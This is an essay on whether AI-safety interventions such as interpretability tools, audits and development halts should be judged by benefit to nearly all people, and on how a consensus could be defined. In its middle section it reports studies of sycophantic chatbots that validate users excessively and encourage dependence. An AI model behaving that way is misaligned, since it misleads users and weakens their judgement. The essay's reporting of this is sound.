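# Should AI-safety interventions be judged by their usefulness to all humans, and can a consensus of everyone be defined?

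## What does it mean to judge an AI-safety intervention by its usefulness to everyone?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than those now in use. An AI-safety intervention is any step meant to make advanced AI less dangerous, which includes research programmes, laws, treaties and pauses in development. People in the field regularly collect and rank these interventions to decide where to spend money and time.

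AI-safety interventions range from research tools to international agreements. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Researchers train a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, in the hope that a person can recognise what each feature stands for. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer test its model for dangerous abilities and failures, ideally before release. An international halt is an agreement among governments that, for some period, nobody will build AI systems beyond a set level of capability.

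AI-safety interventions differ widely in how many people must go along with them. A handful of researchers can build a sparse autoencoder without anyone's permission, and most people will never hear of it. An audit requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and may delay a product that customers are waiting for. A halt to AI development binds companies and states that may oppose it, and for years it affects which technologies everyone lives with. Judging a halt therefore requires asking who benefits and who consents, questions that hardly matter for a sparse autoencoder.

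### One list and its readers

*AI Safety Interventions* is one of the broader collections of interventions. Gunnar Zarncke, who describes himself as a systems architect with experience at start-ups and larger organisations, posted it in November 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI-safety researchers read. He presents it as a top-level index to posts and papers. He gathered much of the material for an internal report at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

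The list begins with a group of earlier overviews, followed by nine headings, mostly divided by method: foundational theories, formal guarantees, interpretability, oversight and training, robustness, behavioural and psychological approaches, operational control, governance, and underexplored interventions. An entry typically has a name, a one-line summary and some links. Sparse autoencoders are one of fifteen entries on interpretability. Audits appear twice among the seven governance entries, as external testing before release and as "attestable audits", in which secure hardware lets an outsider verify the results of a safety benchmark. No entry is devoted to a halt. The closest items are an entry on international coordination, under the underexplored heading, and a link to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

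Zarncke does not say who would gain from any of the interventions he lists or who would pay for them. He hardly needs to, because his list is for people choosing a research project, who want to know what exists and who has written about it. The section on underexplored interventions opens by inviting readers to work on something nobody has tried. One entry there concerns citizen assemblies and stakeholder panels, but Zarncke presents consulting a wider public as one more thing to work on and does not apply the idea to the other entries.

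### Four tests

At least four tests could apply to an entry on a list like this, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

1. **Usefulness to the list's readers.** Does the entry help the people who consult the list, for instance by pointing a researcher to a tractable problem?
2. **Near-universal benefit.** Would the intervention leave nearly all living people better off than they would otherwise be?
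3. **Consensus.** Would nearly all people accept it? A consensus is agreement wide enough to count as the group's view under some stated rule, without requiring every member.
4. **Unanimity.** Would every person accept it, so that a single objection defeats it?

Any intervention that passes the unanimity test also passes the consensus test. Otherwise, passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, a sparse autoencoder may be an excellent project for a doctoral student but make no difference to a bus driver in Lima. Unanimity among some eight billion people is unattainable in practice, but it defines the upper limit of agreement.

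Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a related distinction about AI systems that applies fairly well to interventions. They call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Suppose the owner of a social network builds a recommendation model to increase engagement, finds that it also increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it creates externalities, which are effects on other people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated. A list of interventions can have the same defect if it serves its readers well but ranks highly an intervention that harms people who never see the list. Whether the list's compilers owe those people anything is a separate question.

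Economists have a standard term for a change that has no such victims. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own ranking. The situation with which the change is compared is the *baseline*. A little notation helps to keep this apart from near-universal benefit. Let N be the set of people who count, let w measure how well off a person is, let x be the world with the intervention and b the baseline. Then:

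- x is a Pareto improvement over b if w(x) ≥ w(b) for everyone in N and w(x) > w(b) for at least one person, where w follows that person's own ranking;
- x has near-universal benefit if the share of N for whom w(x) > w(b) is close to one.

Neither Pareto improvement nor near-universal benefit implies the other. An interpretability tool that helps ten researchers and affects nobody else is a Pareto improvement without near-universal benefit. A safety law that protects almost everyone but ruins one company's shareholders has near-universal benefit but is not a Pareto improvement.

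Pareto improvement and near-universal benefit also differ from adding up gains and losses. Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system which creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having. That can be right if the test is the sum of everyone's welfare. But the system is not a Pareto improvement, because the displaced workers lose, and whether nearly everyone benefits depends on how widely the value spreads. Near-universal benefit is also a weak test because it counts how many people lose but ignores how much they lose. An intervention that killed 80 million of eight billion people and made the rest slightly richer would pass, because 99 per cent would benefit.

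### Benefit and agreement come apart

An intervention can benefit everyone without everyone agreeing to it. A Pareto improvement would meet no objection if people understood its effects, cared only about their own situation and answered honestly. Flattering chatbots are a good example of how benefit and agreement can differ in both directions, with people objecting to what benefits them or agreeing to what doesn't.

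Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and validate their users too much. Across 11 models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or an unflattering model, over eight turns of live chat. Those who talked to the flattering model judged themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the work, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated the flattering responses 9 per cent higher in quality.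 So participants preferred advice that seems to have done them harm.

Nobody established who was in the wrong in those 800 quarrels, so some participants' extra confidence may have been justified. Cheng and her colleagues partly address this with two further experiments, which used dilemmas in which a crowd of online readers had already judged the protagonist to be at fault. The effects were larger (participants felt about 62 and 43 per cent more in the right), but these participants only imagined being the protagonist. All the experiments used participants in the United States and measured intentions rather than later behaviour.

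Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more approval than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words had not been their own. Sharma and colleagues also allow for a less worrying explanation, that many people simply want to defer to someone else. Their approval would then accurately reflect what they value.

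One intervention aimed at the problem was the withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model that Cheng's group tested and that had a reputation for pleasing people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after fierce protest. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 because, the company said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Small (2026) reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, while critics called the model dangerously sycophantic and several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. If the critics are right, at least some of the signatories were opposing a step that was good for them.

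The petition doesn't settle whether they were, but the objectors knew things that an outside judge of their welfare might miss. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. That real drawback came to light because people objected. Agreement is therefore some evidence of benefit, though it is weaker evidence when the product itself shapes the user's judgement. Agreement may also matter in its own right, if people are entitled to a say in what others do to them for their own good.

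### Who counts, and what counts as a benefit

Any version of the standard has to fill in three blanks, which are the N, the w and the b of the notation above.

The first question is who counts. Near-universal benefit, as defined here, concerns living people, but Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether the interests of animals and people not yet born should also count. This question matters even more for agreement, since future people can benefit from a treaty but cannot vote on it.

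The second is what counts as a benefit. Gabriel discusses what an AI system should be aligned with, but his options work equally well as accounts of what it means to make someone better off. Three of them matter most for interventions.

On the first account, a person benefits when more of their *preferences* are satisfied. This respects people's own view of their lives, and a Pareto improvement in the strict sense relies on it. Gabriel lists three problems. First, people want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a heavy discount on the future. Second, they have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious, and counting these automatically would restrict other people's freedom. Third, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had little all their life may have learned to want little. Counting only what a person would want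 if informed and rational would require somebody to decide what that is, and a perfectly informed person can still want something self-destructive.

The second account is *welfare*, or what is objectively good for a person. Gabriel mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and argues that people disagree less about this core than about which ends it is rational to pursue. Welfare is therefore a promising measure for a worldwide standard. But this account includes no rule for trading one person's welfare against another's, and following it can mean wronging somebody. In Gabriel's example, using an innocent person as a scapegoat to avert violence might serve a society's collective interest but would still be wrong.

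The third account is *rights*, on which a person benefits when an intervention secures something they can claim against others, such as not being exposed to a lethal risk by a stranger's decision. Rights are not summed across people, so no number of slightly richer people can outweigh the 80 million dead in the example above. Rights also have some claim to wide acceptance. Korinek and Balwit treat human rights as a way for societies to write down the preferences they broadly share, while leaving room for disagreement about the rest. But rights are a coarse measure, because two audits may respect everyone's rights equally well and still differ greatly in how much good they do.

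Whether the withdrawal of GPT-4o harmed its users depends on which of these standards we apply. Judged by their preferences, the people who signed the petition lost something. Judged by welfare, some of them probably gained, while others, for whom the model was a harmless comfort or a good writing aid, probably lost. Judged by rights, most of them neither gained nor lost, unless one thinks a customer has a claim to a particular product or a vulnerable user has a claim to protection from it.

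### Compared with what?

The last blank is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a halt to AI development. A ten-year international halt, followed by more careful development, can be compared with a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI or with one in which developers race to build it without restraint. The example considers two people, a healthy adult and a patient with a disease that kills within ten years unless AI-driven research finds a cure. The table shows each person's chance of being alive in thirty years, counting only deaths from the disease or an AI catastrophe. The figures are invented, and they assume a 10 per cent risk of a fatal catastrophe from the race, a 4 per cent risk after the halt, and an even chance that the race produces the cure in time.

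| | Unrestrained race | Ten-year halt | No advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Patient | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with the race, the halt leaves the healthy adult six percentage points better off and the patient 45 points worse off. Compared with a world without advanced AI, the same halt leaves the healthy adult four points worse off and the patient no worse off, because that world would not have produced the cure either. The halt is therefore not a Pareto improvement in either comparison, but if healthy adults vastly outnumber such patients, it benefits nearly everyone in the first and harms nearly everyone in the second.

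Of the two baselines, the race better fits what would "otherwise" happen, if that is where things are heading. But the developers partly control it. The more recklessly they threaten to proceed, the more generous any restraint looks, and it seems odd that a company could turn a weak concession into a universal benefit by first making the alternative worse. Using a world without advanced AI as the baseline avoids this problem. It measures people's position from before anyone imposed the risk on them, which fits the rights account. But that world may not be achievable, and measured against it, even a halt that saves many lives compared with what will actually happen counts as a loss.

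When deciding whether to adopt a halt, it is probably more useful to compare it with a forecast of what would happen otherwise, which need not be an unrestrained race. Zarncke's list already includes the European Union's AI Act and a developer's own policy for scaling up its models responsibly. If measures like these reduced the risk without a halt from 10 per cent to 5, the healthy adult would gain one point from the halt instead of six, and a ten-year delay in ordinary goods, such as better medicines for lesser illnesses, could easily outweigh that gain. Two people who agree on everything a halt would do could therefore disagree about whether it benefits nearly everyone, because they expect different things to happen without it.

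## Why answer to nearly all people and not to the community that compiles the lists?

At least five arguments support the view that people who propose and rank AI-safety interventions should answer to nearly everyone, even if they write for colleagues and nobody has to follow their rankings. These arguments are based on the claims of people at risk, impartial ethics, the limits of a small group's judgement, the danger of conflict and the danger of acting alone. They differ in strength. Some are reasons to care whether nearly everyone benefits, while others are reasons to care whether people agree.

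### The claim of those who bear the risk

An AI catastrophe could kill people who had no part in building AI, and they seem to have some claim on how others manage that risk. Physicists faced a version of this problem around 1999, when people asked whether a new particle collider could set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. The laboratories asked other physicists to assess the danger. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the level of acceptable risk depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to consult. Those criteria might not match either general opinion or the opinion of experts in risk analysis.

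An experiment with a one-in-100-million chance of killing eight billion people causes 80 deaths in expectation. A physicist is well placed to estimate the chance, but can't determine from physics whether the experiment is worth 80 expected deaths.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply similar reasoning to existential risk studies, the field that examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They propose that policies for reducing such risks should pass through deliberative assemblies and await approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens, because citizens will bear the risk. They also point out that a response to a risk can itself be dangerous. One of their examples is a scheme the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed for a world in which some new technology would devastate civilisation unless people acted to prevent it. Everyone would wear a device with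 cameras and microphones, and officers could order interventions based on its recordings. Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian state would take over such a system.

The case for answering to nearly all people applies most clearly to those who create or shift a risk. A developer who trains a dangerous model exposes strangers to it, and a government that halts AI research may deprive a patient of a cure. Someone who publishes a list of interpretability tools does neither. So the case is strong for surveillance and halts to research, but it hardly applies to sparse autoencoders.

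It also leaves open what people at risk have a claim to. The more plausible reading is that they are entitled to have their interests counted and to hear a justification they could reasonably accept. This supports judging an intervention by who benefits, and perhaps giving people a say, without letting any single person block it. A stronger reading would give each person at risk a veto over policy, which would make unanimity the standard.

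Consulting all eight billion people about every intervention would take too long, but a random sample could consider the few interventions that would bind everyone. Ten minutes of each person's time on a single intervention would total about 1.3 billion hours, or roughly 670,000 working years. If a thousand randomly chosen people each spent two full days on the same question, the total would be about eight working years.

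### Impartial ethics and its limits

Much of the AI-safety community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Most effective altruists think that everyone's welfare counts equally. On that view, the community's own members get no extra weight. If the community had 10,000 members, they would make up about one in 800,000 of the people now alive, and an impartial ranking of interventions would barely change if it left out their interests.

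However, impartiality alone doesn't lead to the standard of near-universal benefit. An impartial utilitarian adds up welfare and would accept losses for many people if others gained enough. They may also count future people, who could far outnumber the living. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future even if humanity never left the Earth. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10<sup>10</sup> lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who reasons this way could impartially recommend a policy that harms nearly everyone now living.

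Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future. Most people who give great weight to the future would presumably refuse too, because they think rights or common sense limit what such a calculation can justify. But that limit doesn't come from impartiality. So impartial ethics is a good argument against the community favouring itself, but a weaker argument for answering to all living people in particular.

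There is also a case for some partiality. Most people think they may give extra weight to their own families and projects. A researcher can choose a thesis topic because it interests her, and a donor can support a friend's laboratory, without showing that humanity as a whole would benefit. Such partiality seems right when people use their own time and money, but it is much less convincing when they make rules that bind others. An official who drafted a law to suit her friends would be abusing her position.

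A narrow readership is not a defect either. A cardiology journal is written for cardiologists, and most patients couldn't follow it, but it is meant to benefit patients. Zarncke's list may work the same way, with specialists using it to build things that protect everyone. But cardiologists can't simply act on what they read, because regulators must approve drugs and patients must consent to treatment. AI safety has fewer such checks, so more depends on how well its specialists judge what would benefit others.

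### How well can a small group judge what others value?

Even a group that sincerely wants to help everyone may misjudge what everyone values, particularly if its members resemble one another. Cremer and Kemp, who first circulated their paper in December 2021, give the most detailed version of this argument. They say that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines three views:

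- *total utilitarianism*, which aims to maximise the total amount of well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence;
- *transhumanism*, which sees value in humans becoming something beyond human, for instance through far longer lives or greater intelligence;
- *strong longtermism*, on which the best choice is often whichever has the best expected effect on the far future.

According to Cremer and Kemp, these views have affected what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's original definition, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find strange.

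Cremer and Kemp claim that the combination of all three views is rare. This seems very likely to be true, but it rests more on how demanding the combination is than on the surveys they cite. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. That shows disagreement among philosophers, but not what the public thinks. Cremer and Kemp also cite 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007, of whom 90 per cent were male, with a median age in the early thirties. As they acknowledge, this shows who joined the association but not how many other people would accept its ideas.

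Cremer and Kemp also try to show that the values affect which interventions people recommend. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord names AI as the largest source of existential risk this century and accepts that slowing or halting its development could help, yet he recommends research on aligned AI instead of a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp suggest that he either wants the technology for what it could bring or assumes that nobody can stop it. The second explanation is a factual belief, not a value, so the example doesn't show that unusual values produced the recommendation. The community's advice has also become more varied since then. A spring 2026 Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke that March at a protest calling for a stop to the AI race.

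Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, make a different criticism in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023). They oppose a narrowly technical approach and want researchers to study AI's risks within the surrounding social systems, according to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) quotes them appealing to years of research on how digital technologies work in society. Their criticism concerns values only indirectly. If a system's safety depends on who uses it and on whom, people who study only the model will miss some of the harm, however good their values are.

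Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023. The meeting brought together AI-safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know things that researchers don't. It also admitted that the precise role of these groups was still an open question.

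Widening the field in this way has a drawback. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that the broader use of "AI safety" deliberately confuses risks to civilisation with complaints about whom image generators depict. His example is uncharitable, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a list that covers every harm anyone associates with AI may no longer help a reader who wants to prevent a particular one.

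Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examine how the community came to share its ideas. An epistemic culture is the set of practices through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They trace the field to three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety), which spread through online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, writes that this culture drives much research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community but don't test its judgement, and a forum or a prize can spread true beliefs as easily as false ones. But if the same few channels train, fund and publish people, agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who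 formed their opinions independently.

There is some journalistic evidence that this happens. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The article describes funders and researchers who work in a handful of buildings in a few cities and are often each other's friends, flatmates or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Zarncke's list has about twice as many entries on interpretability as on governance, which fits Hendrycks's complaint, though it may only reflect how much people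 have written about each.

People who dissent can also suffer for it. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post about a paper she wrote with Kemp, Cremer writes that the two lost friends, collaborators and mentors through disagreements over whether to publish the paper. Some of the disagreement was about whether funders would then refuse to support them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and the paper did come out. But if others expected the same treatment, members of the community would voice less criticism than they privately hold.

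### Expertise, and unpopular views that are right

People outside the field usually can't tell whether an intervention would work. A bus driver in Lima has no way to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found a real feature of a model. Consulting outsiders is also slow in a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere.

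Expertise is a limited reason to defer to the people who compile the lists, because experts know more about what an intervention would do than about whether the results are worth having. Climate policy usually separates these two questions to some extent. Scientists report on what different policies would do, and in some countries a citizens' assembly hears from them before making recommendations. The separation is never perfect, since scientists also choose which effects to study. Cremer and Kemp point to such assemblies as evidence that ordinary people can handle difficult questions. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* argues that people with lived experience can improve evaluations of AI systems too, since these systems adapt to their social surroundings. On this view, outsiders sometimes have factual knowledge that the experts lack.

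Cremer and Kemp go further and claim that democratic groups tend to make better decisions than a wise few. They rely partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. The diverse group does better because its members get stuck in different places. But everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better solution and differs only in how they search for it. So the model gives some reason to think a more varied community would find better safety methods, but it doesn't show that such a community would choose better goals. Real groups can also share biases that make all their members wrong in the same direction.

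Another reply is that majorities have often been terribly wrong. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, held a view that most of his neighbours rejected. If he had waited for a consensus, he would have achieved nothing. Cremer and Kemp concede that a view can be unrepresentative and true. But people with unusual moral views are far more often wrong than right, and they can't reliably tell which they are. Lay also had to persuade people before the law could change, so his example supports a minority's freedom to argue for an intervention more than its freedom to impose one.

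The community is less uniform than its critics sometimes suggest. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI-safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up and modified version of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. There was also no consensus on what mistakes the field had made, though common answers included being too insular, putting people off with extreme views, supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

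These numbers are rough. McLean didn't raise every topic with every person, so ten people who didn't mention a view may still have held it. He picked participants partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement, but nobody from MIRI was available, which would understate it. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews also predate several generations of models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a much larger Delphi study, in which 272 international experts answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. A panel of that size can represent expert opinion far better than 17 interviews can, but even close agreement among its members would not show what non-experts think.

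The interviews are some evidence against the charge of groupthink, but they also make it harder to say what answering to the community would mean. If its members disagree about what the danger is and whether a pause would help, then "what the AI-safety community wants" is no better defined than "what humanity wants". Both need a rule for combining many opinions into one.

### Existential safety without a niche philosophy

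If the field's case depends on unusual moral views, one solution is to make a case that doesn't. Andrew Critch and David Krueger did this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They used the term "existential safety", meaning the prevention of outcomes at least as bad as human extinction, instead of the vaguer "AI safety", which also covers things like accidents with self-driving cars. Critch considers existential safety a cause that most people can understand and agree with, whether or not they have heard of effective altruism or longtermism. Even people who have never thought about the distant future don't want themselves or their children to die.

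Cremer and Kemp reach a similar conclusion from a more critical starting point. They think most people would agree that extinction is bad but disagree about which futures are worth protecting. They therefore recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of what humanity should become.

Critch has also scored areas of research by how much they help existential safety, which gives some idea of how a list might change under this standard. He gave only 1 out of 10 to preference learning, research on getting AI systems to infer what people want, because companies already have strong reasons to do it. He gave 6 to fairness, 8 to work on making systems and their developers accountable, and 8 to interpretability, partly because rival institutions and countries could cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's systems. The order depends heavily on his view that companies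 will do enough preference learning for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone who expected them not to would rank it much higher, while agreeing with Critch about what existential safety is.

This approach can establish that nearly everyone has a reason to want existential safety, but not how much they would give up for it. The forum essay *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* argued that introductions to effective altruism should drop the moral philosophy and just explain the risk. It conceded that a reader could accept the whole argument and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. One commenter replied that this concession reversed the essay's conclusion. The moral philosophy that the essay would leave out might determine how readers rank these problems.

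The gap is largest for interventions that require large sacrifices. Imagine a halt that would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 but delay growth that would lift many people out of poverty. Someone who counts only the present population would see 800,000 lives saved in expectation, and could reasonably weigh them against the poverty. Someone who also counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people would find the halt worth almost any sacrifice. They disagree about the halt even though both think extinction is bad. An appeal to existential safety therefore works best for interventions that require little sacrifice from ordinary people.

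### Leaving people out invites conflict

The remaining arguments are more strategic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had to decide whose wishes to include when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. He considered having the people who build the AI extrapolate only their own wishes. The case for this is that if they care about others, their extrapolated wishes would provide for everyone anyway, and if including everyone is a good idea, they would discover that on reflection.

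Yudkowsky gave two reasons not to leave people out. The first is fairness, since the programmers have no reason to listen to one person more than another. The second is that people who are left out have a motive to fight over who controls the AI. Including all living humans is what game theorists call a Schelling point, the obvious arrangement that people could settle on without endless negotiation.

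In later online discussion of CEV, one participant defended the human-only boundary purely on the second ground. He argued that humans form a natural coalition because they control what future AI systems will care about. Each person would prefer the AI to follow their own values alone, but they include other people because they need to coordinate with them, not because other people have a special moral status. Animals can't build AI or stop anyone from building it, so they get no direct say, though many of the humans who have a say will want to protect them.

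The trouble is that power is very unequal among humans too. A group has a selfish reason to resist an arrangement that excludes it if

p × V > c,

where p is its chance of winning a share by resisting, V is what the share is worth to it and c is the cost of resisting. A nuclear-armed state might have a p of 20 per cent. If it values a share at 100 units and expects resistance to cost 5, it has good reason to resist, because 20 is more than 5. A landless farmer's p is practically zero, so nobody needs to include him to keep the peace. Critics in the same discussion drew the natural conclusion that a real bargain would give far more weight to heads of state and AI company staff than to anyone else. They also doubted that any bargain had ever counted everyone in the world equally.

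Defenders of equal inclusion replied that its simplicity makes it stable. Vegans may want to add animals, longtermists future people, and some believers God. If each group refuses to cooperate without its addition, nobody agrees on anything and the strongest party wins. "Every living person, equally" is hard to distort without others noticing. This is a reasonable argument about what weaker parties should campaign for, but it doesn't show that the strong would accept it. On its own, the threat of conflict supports a consensus only among those who can cause trouble, so including the farmer also requires the argument about fairness.

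Conflict over AI has already begun, but it is hard to say how much of it exclusion has caused. Transformer reports that a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives has raised more than $75 million to oppose the safety movement's aims. It also reports that in April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The article suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable once the community raised the alarm without first building a broad movement that could give people something constructive to do. But the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in a chat group run by PauseAI, so he was hardly shut out of the discussion, though one case can't show whether exclusion leads to violence.

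Including more people can also weaken a cause's focus. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might take up everyone's concerns about AI and neglect the risk of extinction, and that it might reduce the credibility experts now have. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate about AI in any case, and that whoever organises voters will shape the result. Both could be right, since a broad coalition might improve the chances of passing a law but make that law less likely to address extinction as Leicht wants.

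### When anyone can act alone

Some interventions need only one actor. A single company can release a model's weights, and a single laboratory can publish a method that turns out to help attackers. If many actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

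Suppose a step is harmful, and ten actors judge it independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65 per cent. With a hundred such actors, it is nearly certain that at least one will act.

We can also model each actor's estimate of the step's value as the true value plus a normally distributed random error. If the true value is 1.28 standard deviations below zero, each actor has a 10 per cent chance of a positive estimate. The average of the ten estimates will usually be close to the true value, and clearly negative. But the highest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations, so the most optimistic actor typically thinks the step is slightly beneficial.

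The founding of OpenAI may be a real example. According to Transformer, it was partly motivated by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Many people had read the same warnings, but only a few had to believe that a new company would make things safer for it to be founded. Some of the experts McLean later interviewed listed support for the leading AI companies among the field's mistakes. One, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to three big oil companies all founded by people worried about climate change. People still dispute whether OpenAI has made the world more dangerous, but those who thought it would had no way to prevent its founding.

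The simplest remedy is for the ten actors to vote. If their errors are independent and at least six must agree, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. The community could hold this vote among its own members, which seems to undermine the case for asking anyone else. However, the evidence about shared funders, forums and friends suggests that their errors aren't independent.

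The table shows what happens if some of the error is shared. In the middle column, a common assumption has a 5 per cent chance of misleading all ten actors at once, and the rest of each actor's 10 per cent chance of error is independent.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| At least six of ten | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |

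If the people who compile the lists all share an error, voting among themselves does little to correct it, and adding more people from the same community wouldn't help either. They would need people who are likely to be wrong in different ways. That is a reason to look outside the community, but it doesn't require asking nearly everyone. A few dozen well-informed people from different countries and professions might be enough.

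Requiring agreement can also block good actions. If each of ten actors independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial step, and any of them can block it, the chance that it is blocked is 65 per cent. An employee who wants to reveal that her company has hidden a dangerous test result shouldn't have to ask her colleagues first. How much agreement to require should therefore depend on how much a mistake could harm outsiders and whether anyone could undo it. A company can't recall the copies of a model it wrongly believed was safe to release, so it should need more agreement than a researcher who would lose a few months if a new interpretability method failed.

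## Which interventions would leave nearly everyone better off, and who would lose?

Preventing human extinction is the most obvious aim that would benefit nearly everyone, but the means of pursuing it have downsides. A week-long safety test and a decades-long halt to AI development might both reduce the risk of extinction, yet an 80-year-old man could reasonably welcome the test and oppose the halt, because he would probably die before it ended.

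### Survival as a public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Clean air is an example. Human survival is too, because nobody can sell it to some people and withhold it from the rest, and one person's safety from extinction doesn't reduce anyone else's.

Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that leading Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice asked the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good, because the risks are global. They want states to set up an international body and require developers to show that their systems won't cross agreed red lines. They also want funding for independent safety research that would eventually amount to a third of AI research and development. The term "global public good" fits the prevention of extinction better than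 it fits AI safety as a whole. A filter that stops one company's chatbot from giving bad medical advice, for example, protects that company's customers, and the company can charge for it.

People tend to supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each of eight billion people values that reduction at $100. The reduction is worth $800 billion to humanity. But if the developer has 5,000 owners and employees, the reduction is worth only $500,000 to them, so a purely selfish developer wouldn't pay for it.

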